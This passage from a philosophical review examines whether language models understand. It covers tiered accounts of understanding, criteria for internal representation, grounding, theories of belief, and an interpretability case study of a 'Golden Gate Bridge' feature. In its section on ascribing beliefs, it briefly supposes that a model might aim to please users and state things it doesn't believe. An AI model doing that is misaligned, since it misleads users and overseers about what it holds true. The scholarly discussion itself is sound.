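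These points weaken the argument from a single failure more than the argument from a pattern of failures across many related tasks. The kiwi result is such a pattern, and the way models split words into tokens does not explain it. But it concerns models from 2025 or earlier, and Mitchell acknowledges in the same essay that large AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two different mechanisms could produce the wrong answer of 185. The model might have only a stock of cues, one of which turns "but 5 of them" into a subtraction, or it might have a general procedure for adding quantities that such a cue sometimes overrides. Researchers could try to tell these apart by finding the cue inside the model and deleting it. If the model has a general procedure, it should then answer 190 and keep getting such problems right when the numbers and the story change.

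## The case that internal mechanisms amount to understanding

Finding a general procedure for adding quantities inside a model would refute the claim that the model has only a stock of cues. It wouldn't yet show that the model understands anything, since a pocket calculator contains such a procedure too. To get from mechanisms to understanding, defenders of the interpretive view need a further argument. Beckmann and Queloz supply most of it, and with some help from other philosophers it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

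1. To understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects connect.
2. Whether a system understands depends on how it produces its answers, and not only on whether they are right.
3. Some internal states of language models represent things and connect them with one another.
4. So language models understand, to the extent that such states produce their answers.

The conclusion allows for differences between topics. A model might understand subtraction and have only memorised sentences about the French Revolution. Most of the dispute is about premise 3, but a critic could also reject what the other two premises assume.

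### Grasping connections

Philosophers who study knowledge usually distinguish understanding a subject from knowing many facts about it. Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Stephen Grimm and Wayne Riggs describe it as seeing how the parts of something fit together. Beckmann and Queloz build on these accounts and add that understanding should help a person deal with new circumstances and work out what would happen if things were different.

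A railway runs a train every twelve minutes from 5:00 to 20:00. One passenger has memorised all 76 departure times, and another knows the rule. Both can tell you when the next train leaves. If the railway moves the first train to 5:05 and keeps the interval, only the passenger who knows the rule can work out the other departure times.

Michael Friedman in 1974 and Philip Kitcher in 1981 made a similar idea central to their accounts of scientific explanation. On their view, a theory helps us understand the world by unifying it, as Newton's laws do for falling apples, tides and the orbits of planets. Daniel Wilkenfeld later proposed that understanding is a kind of compression. Roughly, people understand a subject better if they can regenerate more of the useful information about it from a compact representation.

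In a well-known criticism, the writer Ted Chiang compared language models to a blurry JPEG of the web, meaning that they store a lossy copy of its text and seem original because they fill in the gaps. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) accepts the comparison with compression, since the best possible predictor of some data is also its best possible compressor, but argues that compression may be how models form representations. Still, compression can't be sufficient for understanding, because a JPEG file compresses a photograph without understanding the scene. The passenger who knows the rule behind the timetable can use it to answer questions about a changed timetable, and the file can't do anything comparable.

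The argument depends heavily on what "grasp" means. Beckmann and Queloz look for a functional counterpart of grasping and find it in internal states that link different things and affect what the model does. A critic who thinks grasping requires conscious insight will reject the first premise on this reading, and no discovery about circuits would change that. The premise also covers connections that differ greatly in depth. Linking Michael Jordan to basketball explains nothing, whereas knowing why the tides follow the moon involves a cause. Beckmann and Queloz respond by ranking kinds of understanding in tiers.

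### Why the route to an answer matters

People usually accept premise 2 because of Block's imaginary lookup machine, which most people judge to understand nothing. In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to a Microsoft study of GPT-4. The Microsoft team gave the model tasks inspired by psychological research on intelligence and concluded from its answers that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

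Grzankowski objects that such tests work on children because we already know a lot about children. A child's brain resembles an adult's, so a similar process probably lies behind a similar answer. Evolution and anatomy support the same inference, less strongly, for a crow that bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle, but not for a silicon system trained on a huge amount of internet text. He compares such a system to Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof, but was in fact responding to unintended cues from his handler and the onlookers. Grzankowski therefore recommends "inner interpretability", which includes mechanistic interpretability.

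Yetman makes the point with a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she succeeds, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road in turn, or turned right at each junction out of habit in a town where this happens to lead to the school. If she fails, she may have had a perfect map and met roadworks. We can't tell from either outcome whether she had a map. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, draw the corresponding distinction between performance and competence. They treat good performance as evidence of competence, though further findings can overturn that evidence.

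Premise 2 makes the interpretive view harder to defend. The most obvious evidence that models understand is their long record of correct answers, and anyone who accepts the premise can no longer rely on that record alone.

### When an internal state represents something

Machine-learning researchers call almost any state between a network's input and its output a representation. In that sense premise 3 is trivially true, and would be true even of a network that had only memorised its training data, so the argument needs a stricter test of what counts as a representation.

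In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. According to Yetman's summary, the pattern represents the property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

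Carrying information has an exact definition. The entropy H of a variable is the average surprise on learning its value, −Σ p log₂ p. The mutual information between an internal state R and a property z is the amount by which knowing R reduces the entropy of z:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Suppose half of a set of texts are about California, so the entropy of the topic, H(z), is 1 bit. If R is active for 90 percent of the Californian texts and 10 percent of the others, knowing R reduces the entropy to about 0.47 bits, so R carries about 0.53 bits of information about the topic. If R is active equally often for both kinds of text, it carries no information about the topic.

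Information of this sort is everywhere, so Yetman adds three conditions, which he illustrates with a map of Toronto. First, the system must be able to exploit the information, as someone does when navigating by the map but not when mopping up milk with it. Second, exploiting the information must enable behaviour that is related to the property and robust to small changes in circumstances. Third, the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink for a driver, because the driver's use of it has nothing to do with ink. Yetman holds that the four conditions together are sufficient for representation, but leaves open whether each is necessary.

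In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models satisfy five conditions taken from rival theories: carrying information, causing behaviour, taking part in recognisable reasoning, mirroring the structure of what is represented, and arising from a selection process. Researchers can check most of these conditions with probes and interventions. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that some of the conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them a little.

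Yetman rejects Harding's condition that a representation must be able to be wrong. He argues that accuracy doesn't by itself explain success. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who uses only motorways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), which sets out what it would take for a model to have beliefs, treats Harding's condition as redundant for its own purposes.

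Yetman is right that accuracy and success don't always go together, but his examples still require a standard of error. We can call the second map mostly wrong only if we already know what it is supposed to depict. The same problem arises for a state that responds to zebras and occasionally to mules painted with stripes. We want to say that it represents zebras and misfires on the mules, but if a state represented whatever activates it, this one would represent "zebra or painted mule" and could never misfire.

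Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look to a system's history for the missing standard, an idea drawn from theories of biological function. A frog snaps at small dark things that fly past. This habit became established because most of those things were flies, which are food. The habit is therefore for catching food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, even though the pellet triggered the habit in the normal way.

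Beckmann and Queloz apply the same reasoning to models. Training preserves and strengthens internal states because they help lower the loss. If a state took shape because it tracked the Golden Gate Bridge, then tracking that bridge is its function, and its activation by the Brooklyn Bridge is an error. The comparison with evolution is imperfect because weight changes, unlike mutations, aren't random. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that this difference doesn't matter, since both processes establish what counts as normal working and what counts as a fault. I think they are right, but their reply doesn't settle which function training gives a particular state.

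### From structure to the world

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the states concern only words. A network that gets good at predicting text will form internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that we should therefore expect efficient prediction to produce a state correlated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the correlation alone doesn't make the state about the bridge.

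The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic version of this worry in 1990, when most AI programs manipulated symbols by explicit rules. He asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains some unfamiliar shapes by means of other unfamiliar shapes, so the learner goes round and round without ever reaching the things the words stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face the same difficulty with vectors in place of symbols, and that much of the debate about it runs together five senses of "grounding":

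| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and something in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the sight of a pitch |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' views of what one of them has said | Asking someone to rephrase a remark |
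| Epistemic | A word and entries in a store of facts | A medical program that checks symptoms against its rules |

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding solves the problem. Harnad proposed tying symbols to sensory images, but this links one internal representation to another, and the image then needs its own connection to the world. They therefore consider a camera neither necessary nor sufficient. Goldstein and Levinstein give more weight to cameras, pointing out that many current models process images and text together, so even a successful argument against text-only models would not apply to them. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, though, adding images doesn't answer the objection by itself, because an image inside a network is also a list of numbers.

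Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics in linguistics, that training a system on text does not mean it can represent only text. People learn spoken language from sound, and nobody infers that they can represent only sounds. The paper is about grammar, however, and the comparison helps less with how words refer to things, because a child who hears the word "dog" can often see the dog.

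Goldstein and Levinstein point to an indirect causal connection between models and the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes a model's cat-related activations. A barometer also represents a coming storm without touching it, because a fall in air pressure affects both. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a serious obstacle to this account because people constantly write about things that are absent, long gone, or fictional, so a word's appearance is poor evidence that the thing it names is nearby. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a capable system could form hypotheses about what produced the text, as physicists do about particles they can't see, but they admit that direct evidence of models doing this is limited.

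#### Selection history

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can connect a model's states to the world by giving those states functions that involve the world. They rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. Williams, who reasons along similar lines, explains that this stage matters because human raters can reject an answer for being false, whereas next-token prediction rewards probable text whether or not it is true. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed for a while, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would correctly predict what people write.

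However, raters can only reject answers they recognise as false. If most of them had missed the news about Kraków, their feedback would also favour "Warsaw". One could therefore say that the function they select for is satisfying raters, and that telling the truth is often a means to it. Raters also judge whole replies, so it takes a further argument to show that their judgements gave a function to one particular direction in activation space, especially if that direction had already formed during next-token training.

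A model trained only to predict text could still have states whose function is to represent the world, if representing the world helped it predict. Williams imagines such a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first retrieve the correct capital and then shift its answer towards a typical mistake, or it might equally go straight from the wording to the mistake.

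*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. The question is fair because Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly decline to say that models understand anything. In the argument above, grounding would only remove an obstacle to premise 3. The step to understanding would still depend on the premise about grasping connections.

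#### Structural correspondence

A map represents a city partly because distances on the paper match distances on the ground. Similarly, cells in a rat's hippocampus respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the surroundings. In several models of how mammals plan routes, the animal uses this pattern to find a short way to a goal. If a language model's states mirrored the world in the same way, they could represent it even without input from a camera. Researchers have reported such matches, for instance that words for similar colours produce similar activations.

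Williams warns that correspondences are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog would still not represent asteroids. For a correspondence to count as representation, he therefore requires that later processing respond to the relations between the internal states, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match the ones outside the system.

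Text-only models make the second requirement hard to check, because the statistics of text also mirror the world. People use "navy" and "turquoise" in ways that partly reflect how the colours look. The model may be exploiting a match with patterns of word use, and the match with the colours may be a side effect. Williams proposes separating the two with an experiment on cases where the world and the text differ, of which he thinks there are probably many. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers would adjust the arrangement of a layer's activations to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the output more.

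The closest study Williams found was from 2023, by Chen and colleagues, who shifted activations for city names away from the values that matched the cities' true coordinates. The models then got worse at naming the right country. This supports a correspondence with geography, but Chen and colleagues didn't test the rival correspondence with word statistics. They also scored answers by whether they were true, but Williams thinks probability is the right measure of success for models trained only to predict text, as these were.

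Structure alone may also leave open what a representation refers to, just as an unlabelled street plan can fit many cities. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this possibility and suggest combining structure with other conditions. Williams in effect does so by using a model's training history to decide what counts as success. The combination looks more promising than either reply alone, but it is still uncertain what training selects for.

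#### Reference inherited from speakers

People often refer to things they could not identify. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false about elms, because the word gets its reference from a community where others can tell the difference. Goldstein and Levinstein report a proposal by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that models might belong to our linguistic community in the relevant sense. The models' words would then refer to elms or Paris just as ours do, even if the models had no psychology.

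This is quite a strong reply to the claim that a model's output is meaningless, but it offers little support for premise 3 because it concerns the words a model produces, not the states inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who knows no French reading French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. The sentences may well mean something, but the reader doesn't understand them. The reply also may not cover all of a model's output, since Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that some kinds could be meaningful only if the model were a genuine speaker.

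### Ascribing beliefs from behaviour

Interpretationism, a theory of mind distinct from the interpretive view despite its name, avoids much of this because it doesn't require looking inside a system. It holds that a system has beliefs if ascribing them is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. Someone who has never read a chess program's code can still predict that it will move its queen out of danger. Daniel Dennett argued that such predictions reflect real patterns. On his account, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a full listing, so an observer who ignores it misses something. Futrell and Mahowald apply the same notion to grammar, and regard the structures linguists describe as real patterns that help explain both brains and language models.

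Donald Davidson, another prominent interpretationist, held that we can work out what a stranger's speech means only by assuming that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and consistent. Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together, so that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On that definition, a system without desires has no beliefs, however much information its internal states carry.

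Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against interpretationism and representationalism. Representationalism, the view of Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, holds that a belief is an internal state with the right content and role. They consider the evidence strong that models have internal representations, but inconclusive that models have stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that being limited to text is the main problem, since a person who could act only by typing might still have plenty of beliefs and desires. Their best evidence for dispositions to act comes from coding agents, which break a large task into steps, write and test code, and change their plan when a test fails. This behavior is easy to describe in terms of what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. But the user sets the goal, and they note that an agent typically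 starts each session without memories of earlier ones. Its apparent aims may also be a patchwork of tendencies from different stages of training and from the instructions in the prompt.

They consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour considerably, which makes it hard to find one goal behind all its answers. They offer two possible replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model may have a stable goal after all, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes produce statements it doesn't believe. The second reply risks explaining away any inconsistency. To test it, researchers would need evidence of the model's beliefs that doesn't depend on its outputs, and they could only get that from its internal states.

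This is one reason Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists have an easier task. Researchers can record and alter every activation in a model whose weights they have, which nobody can do with a human brain. Instability is still a problem on this approach, since a state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another may not have the role a belief requires. But researchers can at least find out whether the state was still there when the wording changed.

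The two theories can therefore disagree about a single model. Suppose a model has an internal state that links Australia to Canberra, and altering this state changes its answers to many questions about the country. The model answers "Canberra" when a user asks for the capital, but agrees when the user insists that it is Sydney. If the state was still active during the second answer, a representationalist can say that the model represented Canberra as the capital throughout and that some other process overrode it. An interpretationist has to make sense of the answers together, and may decide that the model has no settled belief about the matter. An interpretationist who goes by behaviour alone has every reason to ascribe beliefs to Block's lookup machine, because its conversation is coherent, whereas a representationalist would deny that it has any, because it contains only stored sentences.

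Premise 2 follows the representationalist view of the lookup machine. An interpretationist could reject that premise and still hold that language models understand, but would then have to argue from the stability of the models' behaviour, where Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence weakest.

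## Accounts that divide understanding into tiers

Philosophers usually treat knowledge as all or nothing: a person either knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia or doesn't. Understanding seems to come in degrees, since two engineers can both understand why a bridge collapsed while one understands it better. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (2026), which develops a formal logic for such comparisons, cites this difference as a prominent reason for distinguishing understanding from knowledge. If understanding has degrees, we have to decide how much is enough before we can say whether a language model understands a subject.

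Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, argue that the yes-or-no question wrongly assumes understanding is a single thing. Suppose someone carrying a heavy box walks towards a closed door, looks at a bystander and calls out "Door!" A bystander who answers "Yes, it is" knows what the word refers to but has missed the request. Sahlgren and Carlsson separate four kinds of understanding. Structural understanding lets the bystander use "door" correctly in sentences, referential understanding lets them pick out a door, social understanding lets them see that the person wants help, and performative understanding lets them open the door.

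Sahlgren and Carlsson also deny that these kinds of understanding form a single scale. A scripted program that books restaurant tables can sort a caller's replies into a few intentions, while a language model can come close to human scores in reading comprehension without having any plans of its own. Sahlgren and Carlsson consider it nonsensical to ask which of the two understands language more fully.

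Tiered accounts distinguish several kinds of understanding and rank them. Beckmann and Queloz give the most detailed one, in a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*. They apply it to single tasks rather than whole models, since one model can use very different mechanisms for different questions. The lowest tier of their hierarchy consists of mechanisms that involve no understanding, such as reciting training text. The tiers above it are, in ascending order, conceptual, state-of-the-world and principled understanding.

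### Concepts, facts and principles

A chess question can illustrate all three. White has a rook on e1 and a king on g1, and Black has a knight on e5 and a king on e8. A user describes this position to a language model and asks whether Black may move the knight. The answer is no, because any knight move would expose the black king to attack by the rook, which the rules forbid. Chess players call this a pin. A model could answer "no" only because its training text contained this question, in which case it would understand nothing about the position.

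Conceptual understanding means connecting the different appearances of one thing or property. Beckmann and Queloz tie it to features. In a model with a concept of a pin, one feature would respond to "the knight is pinned", to "the knight can't leave without exposing the king" and to the German word "gefesselt". It would respond much less to other chess tactics, and changing it would change what the model writes about the position. Beckmann and Queloz also include links that belong to the meaning of a concept, such as the link between a pin and a piece that shields another. On their account, a model lacks the concept if unrelated states handle the different phrasings, if the supposed pin feature responds just as strongly to any clever move, or if later layers don't use the feature.

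State-of-the-world understanding means connecting features into facts that could have been otherwise. Some of these facts stay the same, such as the computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. The model stores the connection in its weights, mainly in the feed-forward layers, where one feature activates another. Other facts change while the model reads. If Black's king moves to d8 and White's king to h1, the rook no longer pins the knight, so Black may move the knight. To follow such changes, the model needs an internal record of the board that it updates after each move. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of such a record comes from the small network trained on Othello moves.

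A model lacks understanding of fixed facts if it produces "Kasparov" only after a familiar string of words, and swapping its representation of Deep Blue for that of another computer doesn't change its answer. It lacks understanding of changing facts if its internal record still has the king on e8 after the king has moved. A successful probe alone wouldn't establish either kind of understanding.

Principled understanding means grasping the rule that unifies many facts. The corresponding structure in a model is a compact circuit that computes the right answers for a whole class of cases, so the model no longer needs to store them. A bishop on b5 pinning a knight on d7 to a king on e8 looks quite different from the pin along the e-file, but both pins follow from the rule against exposing one's own king. In a model that has grasped the rule, the same circuit should handle both positions and others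 that appear in no chess book. If the model fails on unfamiliar positions, or if researchers can delete the circuit without affecting the model's answers, the model was relying on something else.

Many models contain a circuit called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. It completes "Michael Jordan" and random strings equally well. Although this procedure is general, Beckmann and Queloz consider it only a step towards principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

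### Rules fixed in training and rules found while answering

A circuit that forms in training does not change after training ends. Beckmann and Queloz therefore distinguish crystallised understanding, in which a model applies rules it learned in training, from fluid understanding, in which it finds and applies a new rule while answering. They adapt the terms from psychology, where crystallised intelligence is the use of acquired knowledge and practised skill, and fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems while relying little on earlier learning.

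Suppose a user invents a chess piece and gives only three of its moves: from a1 to d2, from d2 to e5, and from e5 to h6. The piece always goes three squares in one direction and one square to the side. A model with fluid understanding would infer this rule and conclude that the piece can go from c3 to f4. A model that could only apply rules from its training might treat the piece as a knight and send it to e4. Beckmann and Queloz cite the ARC puzzles as the main test of this ability. In one such puzzle, the solver might see coloured grids in which blue pixels fall until they hit a red one, and have to find the rule. They write that language models usually do worse on these puzzles than people do, but models' scores have risen a great deal since.

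Beckmann and Queloz use the distinction to reply to critics such as Chollet and Kambhampati, who say that models only combine stored templates or procedures. They accept this criticism as a limit on fluid understanding, but argue that a stored procedure can still capture the structure of a problem well enough to count as crystallised understanding.

The same contrast appears within state-of-the-world understanding, between facts stored in the weights and a record the model revises as it reads. It could also apply to concepts, for instance when a prompt introduces a made-up word and the model has to recognise new examples. The account therefore has two dimensions: what the model connects, and whether the connection comes from training or from the text it is reading.

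### What other schemes grade

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, grade nothing but answers. They define a subject by a set of questions, with a probability for how likely each is to come up, and score every answer from 0 to 1. A system understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

average score ≥ passing grade

probability of a score of 0 ≤ a very small limit

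Ridiculous answers score 0. "I don't know" can earn a high score if the problem is unsolved, but possibly a 0 if the question is what 1 + 1 is. With a passing grade of 0.7, a chess model could pass despite misjudging many difficult positions, but not if it regularly moved knights along diagonals. For a system to have a 95 percent chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, its chance of giving one on each question can be at most about 0.0005. To confirm this with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need to ask roughly 5,800 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose asking for explanations as well, because a good explanation in effect answers many similar questions. In 2024 they judged that language models met the standard only for very narrow subjects, such as naming capital cities.

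Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, they hold that a concept means no more than its practical consequences. On this view, examining a system's internal states adds nothing to what its answers show, so they would have to accept that Block's lookup machine understands.

*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore, 2022) compares three definitions of understanding. Understanding as mapping pairs each expression with its correct meaning. Understanding as reliability requires only that one speaker can count on another to respond in certain ways. Understanding as representation requires that a remark produce in the listener an internal representation similar enough to the one the speaker intended. Moore considers reliability necessary, representation sufficient, and mapping neither. A thermostat represents the temperature, but its representation doesn't resemble a person's, so it doesn't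 understand "it's cold in here".

Similarity to people matters much less to Beckmann and Queloz. Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that adds numbers by combining rotations around a circle, which is not how schoolchildren add. Moore is explicitly concerned with understanding human language and accepts that models understand parts of it, but warns against saying without qualification that they "understand", because they don't do so the way people understand each other.

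The philosopher Alison Hills instead describes understanding through a list of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the conclusion from the reason or find the reason for the conclusion, and can do the same in similar cases. Other philosophers reply that these are no more than the abilities needed to know a correct explanation. Hills's list is useful for assessing language models because a model could have some of the abilities without the others. For example, it might recite a good explanation of pins in chess and still allow a pinned knight to make an illegal move.

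*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), by the linguist Mahowald with Blank and colleagues, divides abilities by subject matter into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, which lets a speaker say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the situation and social skill. The paper bases this division on the human brain. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. The paper found that models from 2024 or earlier were close to human level in formal English but uneven in functional competence.

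In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether the same division exists inside models. They searched five models for the circuit behind each of five formal and five functional tasks. If the models were organised like the brain, the formal circuits should share many components with one another and few with the functional circuits. The formal circuits did share few components with the functional ones, but they also shared few with one another. When the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks, formal circuits did better on formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse was true of functional circuits. The division therefore appears in what the circuits can do but not clearly in which components they use. A tiered account could have the same problem, since a category that describes abilities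 well may not match a single kind of structure.

Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, distinguishes three ways a system's words can get their meaning. Functional grounding comes from a symbol's role within the system, social grounding from taking part in a community's use of language, and causal grounding from contact with the things the words refer to. Each is a matter of degree, and none ranks above the others. Lyre also uses chess as an example. The bishop is the piece that moves diagonally, so MuZero, which learned the game by playing against itself, can acquire the bishop's full functional role, but it doesn't take part in chess as a social practice. Lyre concludes that language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and, through human writing, indirect causal grounding.

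Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes three ways to regard a language model: as a mindless machine, as a role-player to which we ascribe thoughts only as a convenience, or as a minimal agent with some real beliefs and desires. These are competing interpretations, not levels that a model can move through. Shevlin does treat belief as a matter of degree, since a state can be more or less belief-like in several respects, including how it responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other beliefs. For example, a chess computer's "beliefs" combine only with others about the game, while a language model's cover almost anything people write about.

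Applied to the pinned knight, the schemes lead to quite different investigations:

| Scheme | What it asks about the model |
|---|---|
| Leyton-Brown and Shoham | Does it score well on random chess questions and almost never answer absurdly? |
| Moore | Does it form a representation of the position similar to a person's? |
| Hills | Can it explain why the knight must stay, and explain other pins too? |
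| Mahowald and colleagues | If it fails, does it fail in its English or in its reasoning about the board? |
| Lyre | What role does "knight" play in its inferences, in its exchanges with players, and in its links to real games? |
| Shevlin | Does its apparent belief about the knight respond to evidence and guide its other answers? |

### Whether the tiers are really ranked

Conceptual understanding seems to come before state-of-the-world understanding, since a model can't connect a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge with one for San Francisco unless it has both. But the boundary between the two tiers isn't clear. Beckmann and Queloz count the link from "cat" to "mammal" as conceptual, because it belongs to the meaning of "cat", and the link from the bridge to San Francisco as factual. By their own description, the feed-forward layers store both links in the same way. They acknowledge that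 philosophers dispute whether meaning and fact can be sharply separated, and reply that both sides still see a significant difference. But that difference lies in what the links are about, and nobody could find it by looking at the weights alone. This weakens their claim that each tier corresponds to its own level of computational organisation.

A model can arguably have principled understanding without state-of-the-world understanding. The network that adds by rotation works with numbers on a dial of 113 positions, where 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised the sums in its training data, then developed a general circuit, and then training removed most of what it had memorised. The finished network doesn't track any changing situation. Beckmann and Queloz could say that it still grasps the fact that 55 + 71 gives 13, but it now gets this fact from the circuit, so its grasp of the facts depends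 on its grasp of the principle, although the ranking of the tiers suggests the opposite.

Keeping track of a situation may also require rules. When a chess player castles, the king and a rook both move, so a model needs some equivalent of the castling rule to update its record of the board correctly. A large set of heuristics might provide this. But if the model has a compact circuit for it, its state-of-the-world understanding depends on principled understanding.

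The ranking is easier to defend if it is based on reach. A feature unifies descriptions of one thing, while a rule covers cases absent from the model's training data. Reach is a matter of degree, though. A circuit that detects pins along files but not along diagonals covers more than a list of positions and less than the full rule. Beckmann and Queloz require correct outputs for an entire class of inputs, and almost any circuit can meet that requirement if the class is narrow enough. The tier is therefore informative only if researchers define the class before they examine the circuit.

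### One word for a circuit and a scientist

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It relies on facts of geometry, replaces many separate sums with one method, and correctly answers sums that were not in the training data. They add that it has wide scope and reflects a pursuit of simplicity.

Unlike the circuit, a physicist who understands gravitation can explain the tides to a student, recognise a case where Newton's law is inaccurate, and say which observations would count against it. Of the abilities on Hills's list, the circuit can only draw conclusions, both in cases from its training and in new ones. It also handles only 12,769 possible inputs, the ordered pairs of numbers on a dial with 113 positions.

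Simplicity is the least convincing of the conditions. The engineers penalised large weights during training, which pushed the network towards a compact solution. A physicist, by contrast, can give reasons for preferring a simple law and apply that preference to the next problem. Beckmann and Queloz themselves conclude that language models don't strive for simplicity as people do, and that good circuits often run alongside shallow shortcuts.

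They respond to this kind of objection by arguing that we need concepts of understanding less closely tied to the human case. An example from Shevlin supports this. Vertebrate and insect eyes detect light with cells that work differently, yet biologists describe both animals as seeing, because they also study vision at a level that covers both mechanisms. A shared word is useful if what we learn about one case helps us predict the other. We expect someone who understands addition to answer new sums correctly and to notice when a shopping problem calls for addition. The circuit does only the first. It is therefore fair to say that it "understands addition on this dial", but saying that it "understands addition" would lead us to expect abilities it lacks.

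The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether computers can think to asking whether submarines can swim, which suggests that the dispute is about words. Shevlin largely agrees that the answer tells us little about what a system can do. But users of companion chatbots want to know whether the chatbot understands them, and Shevlin points out that a technical report on its architecture wouldn't necessarily satisfy them.

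### Whether the tiers explain anything

Researchers who know that a network adds by combining rotations learn nothing more about how it works by saying that it has principled understanding. The tier labels do summarise what to expect. A model with a concept should cope with new wordings, one that tracks a situation should cope with changes in it, and one that has grasped a rule should cope with unfamiliar cases. These predictions can fail, so the labels have some content. But researchers could make the same predictions from the mechanisms alone, without the tiers.

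The tiers add a link between particular mechanisms and the philosophical accounts of understanding as a grasp of connections. This link should matter to critics who accept those accounts, but not to those who think understanding requires conscious insight or a body.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods which match features or circuits with everyday psychological categories are too fragile, and that behaviour should be tested rigorously across many realistic contexts. For example, a feature labelled "pin" might respond to pins in the researchers' test positions but to something else in a newspaper's chess column. Beckmann and Queloz can accept much of this, since they treat success on unseen cases as part of the evidence and admit that shortcuts can override a sound circuit. To credit a model with understanding pins, researchers would then need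 to find the circuit and measure how often it determines the answer when the position, wording and language vary.

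## Whether models hold concepts or only word associations

To understand the Golden Gate Bridge as a concept, a model would need a single internal state for the bridge, however a text refers to it. A model with only word associations would lack this state, but it could still link "Golden Gate" to "orange", "suspension" and "San Francisco" because people often write these words near each other. The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because a state that responds to the bridge will also respond to the words people use about it.

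### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known candidate for such a state comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with room for about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Essentially all of the texts that most strongly activated one feature in the largest autoencoder referred to the Golden Gate Bridge.

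The researchers then checked the feature's sensitivity, meaning how reliably it responds when the bridge comes up. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every case, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to images of the bridge, which Claude 3 Sonnet can process, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder on text alone. They call the sensitivity test only a basic check, because they had no unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. An encyclopedia's opening sentence is about as explicit as a reference to the bridge can be, so the test provides little evidence of how the feature responds to passing allusions.

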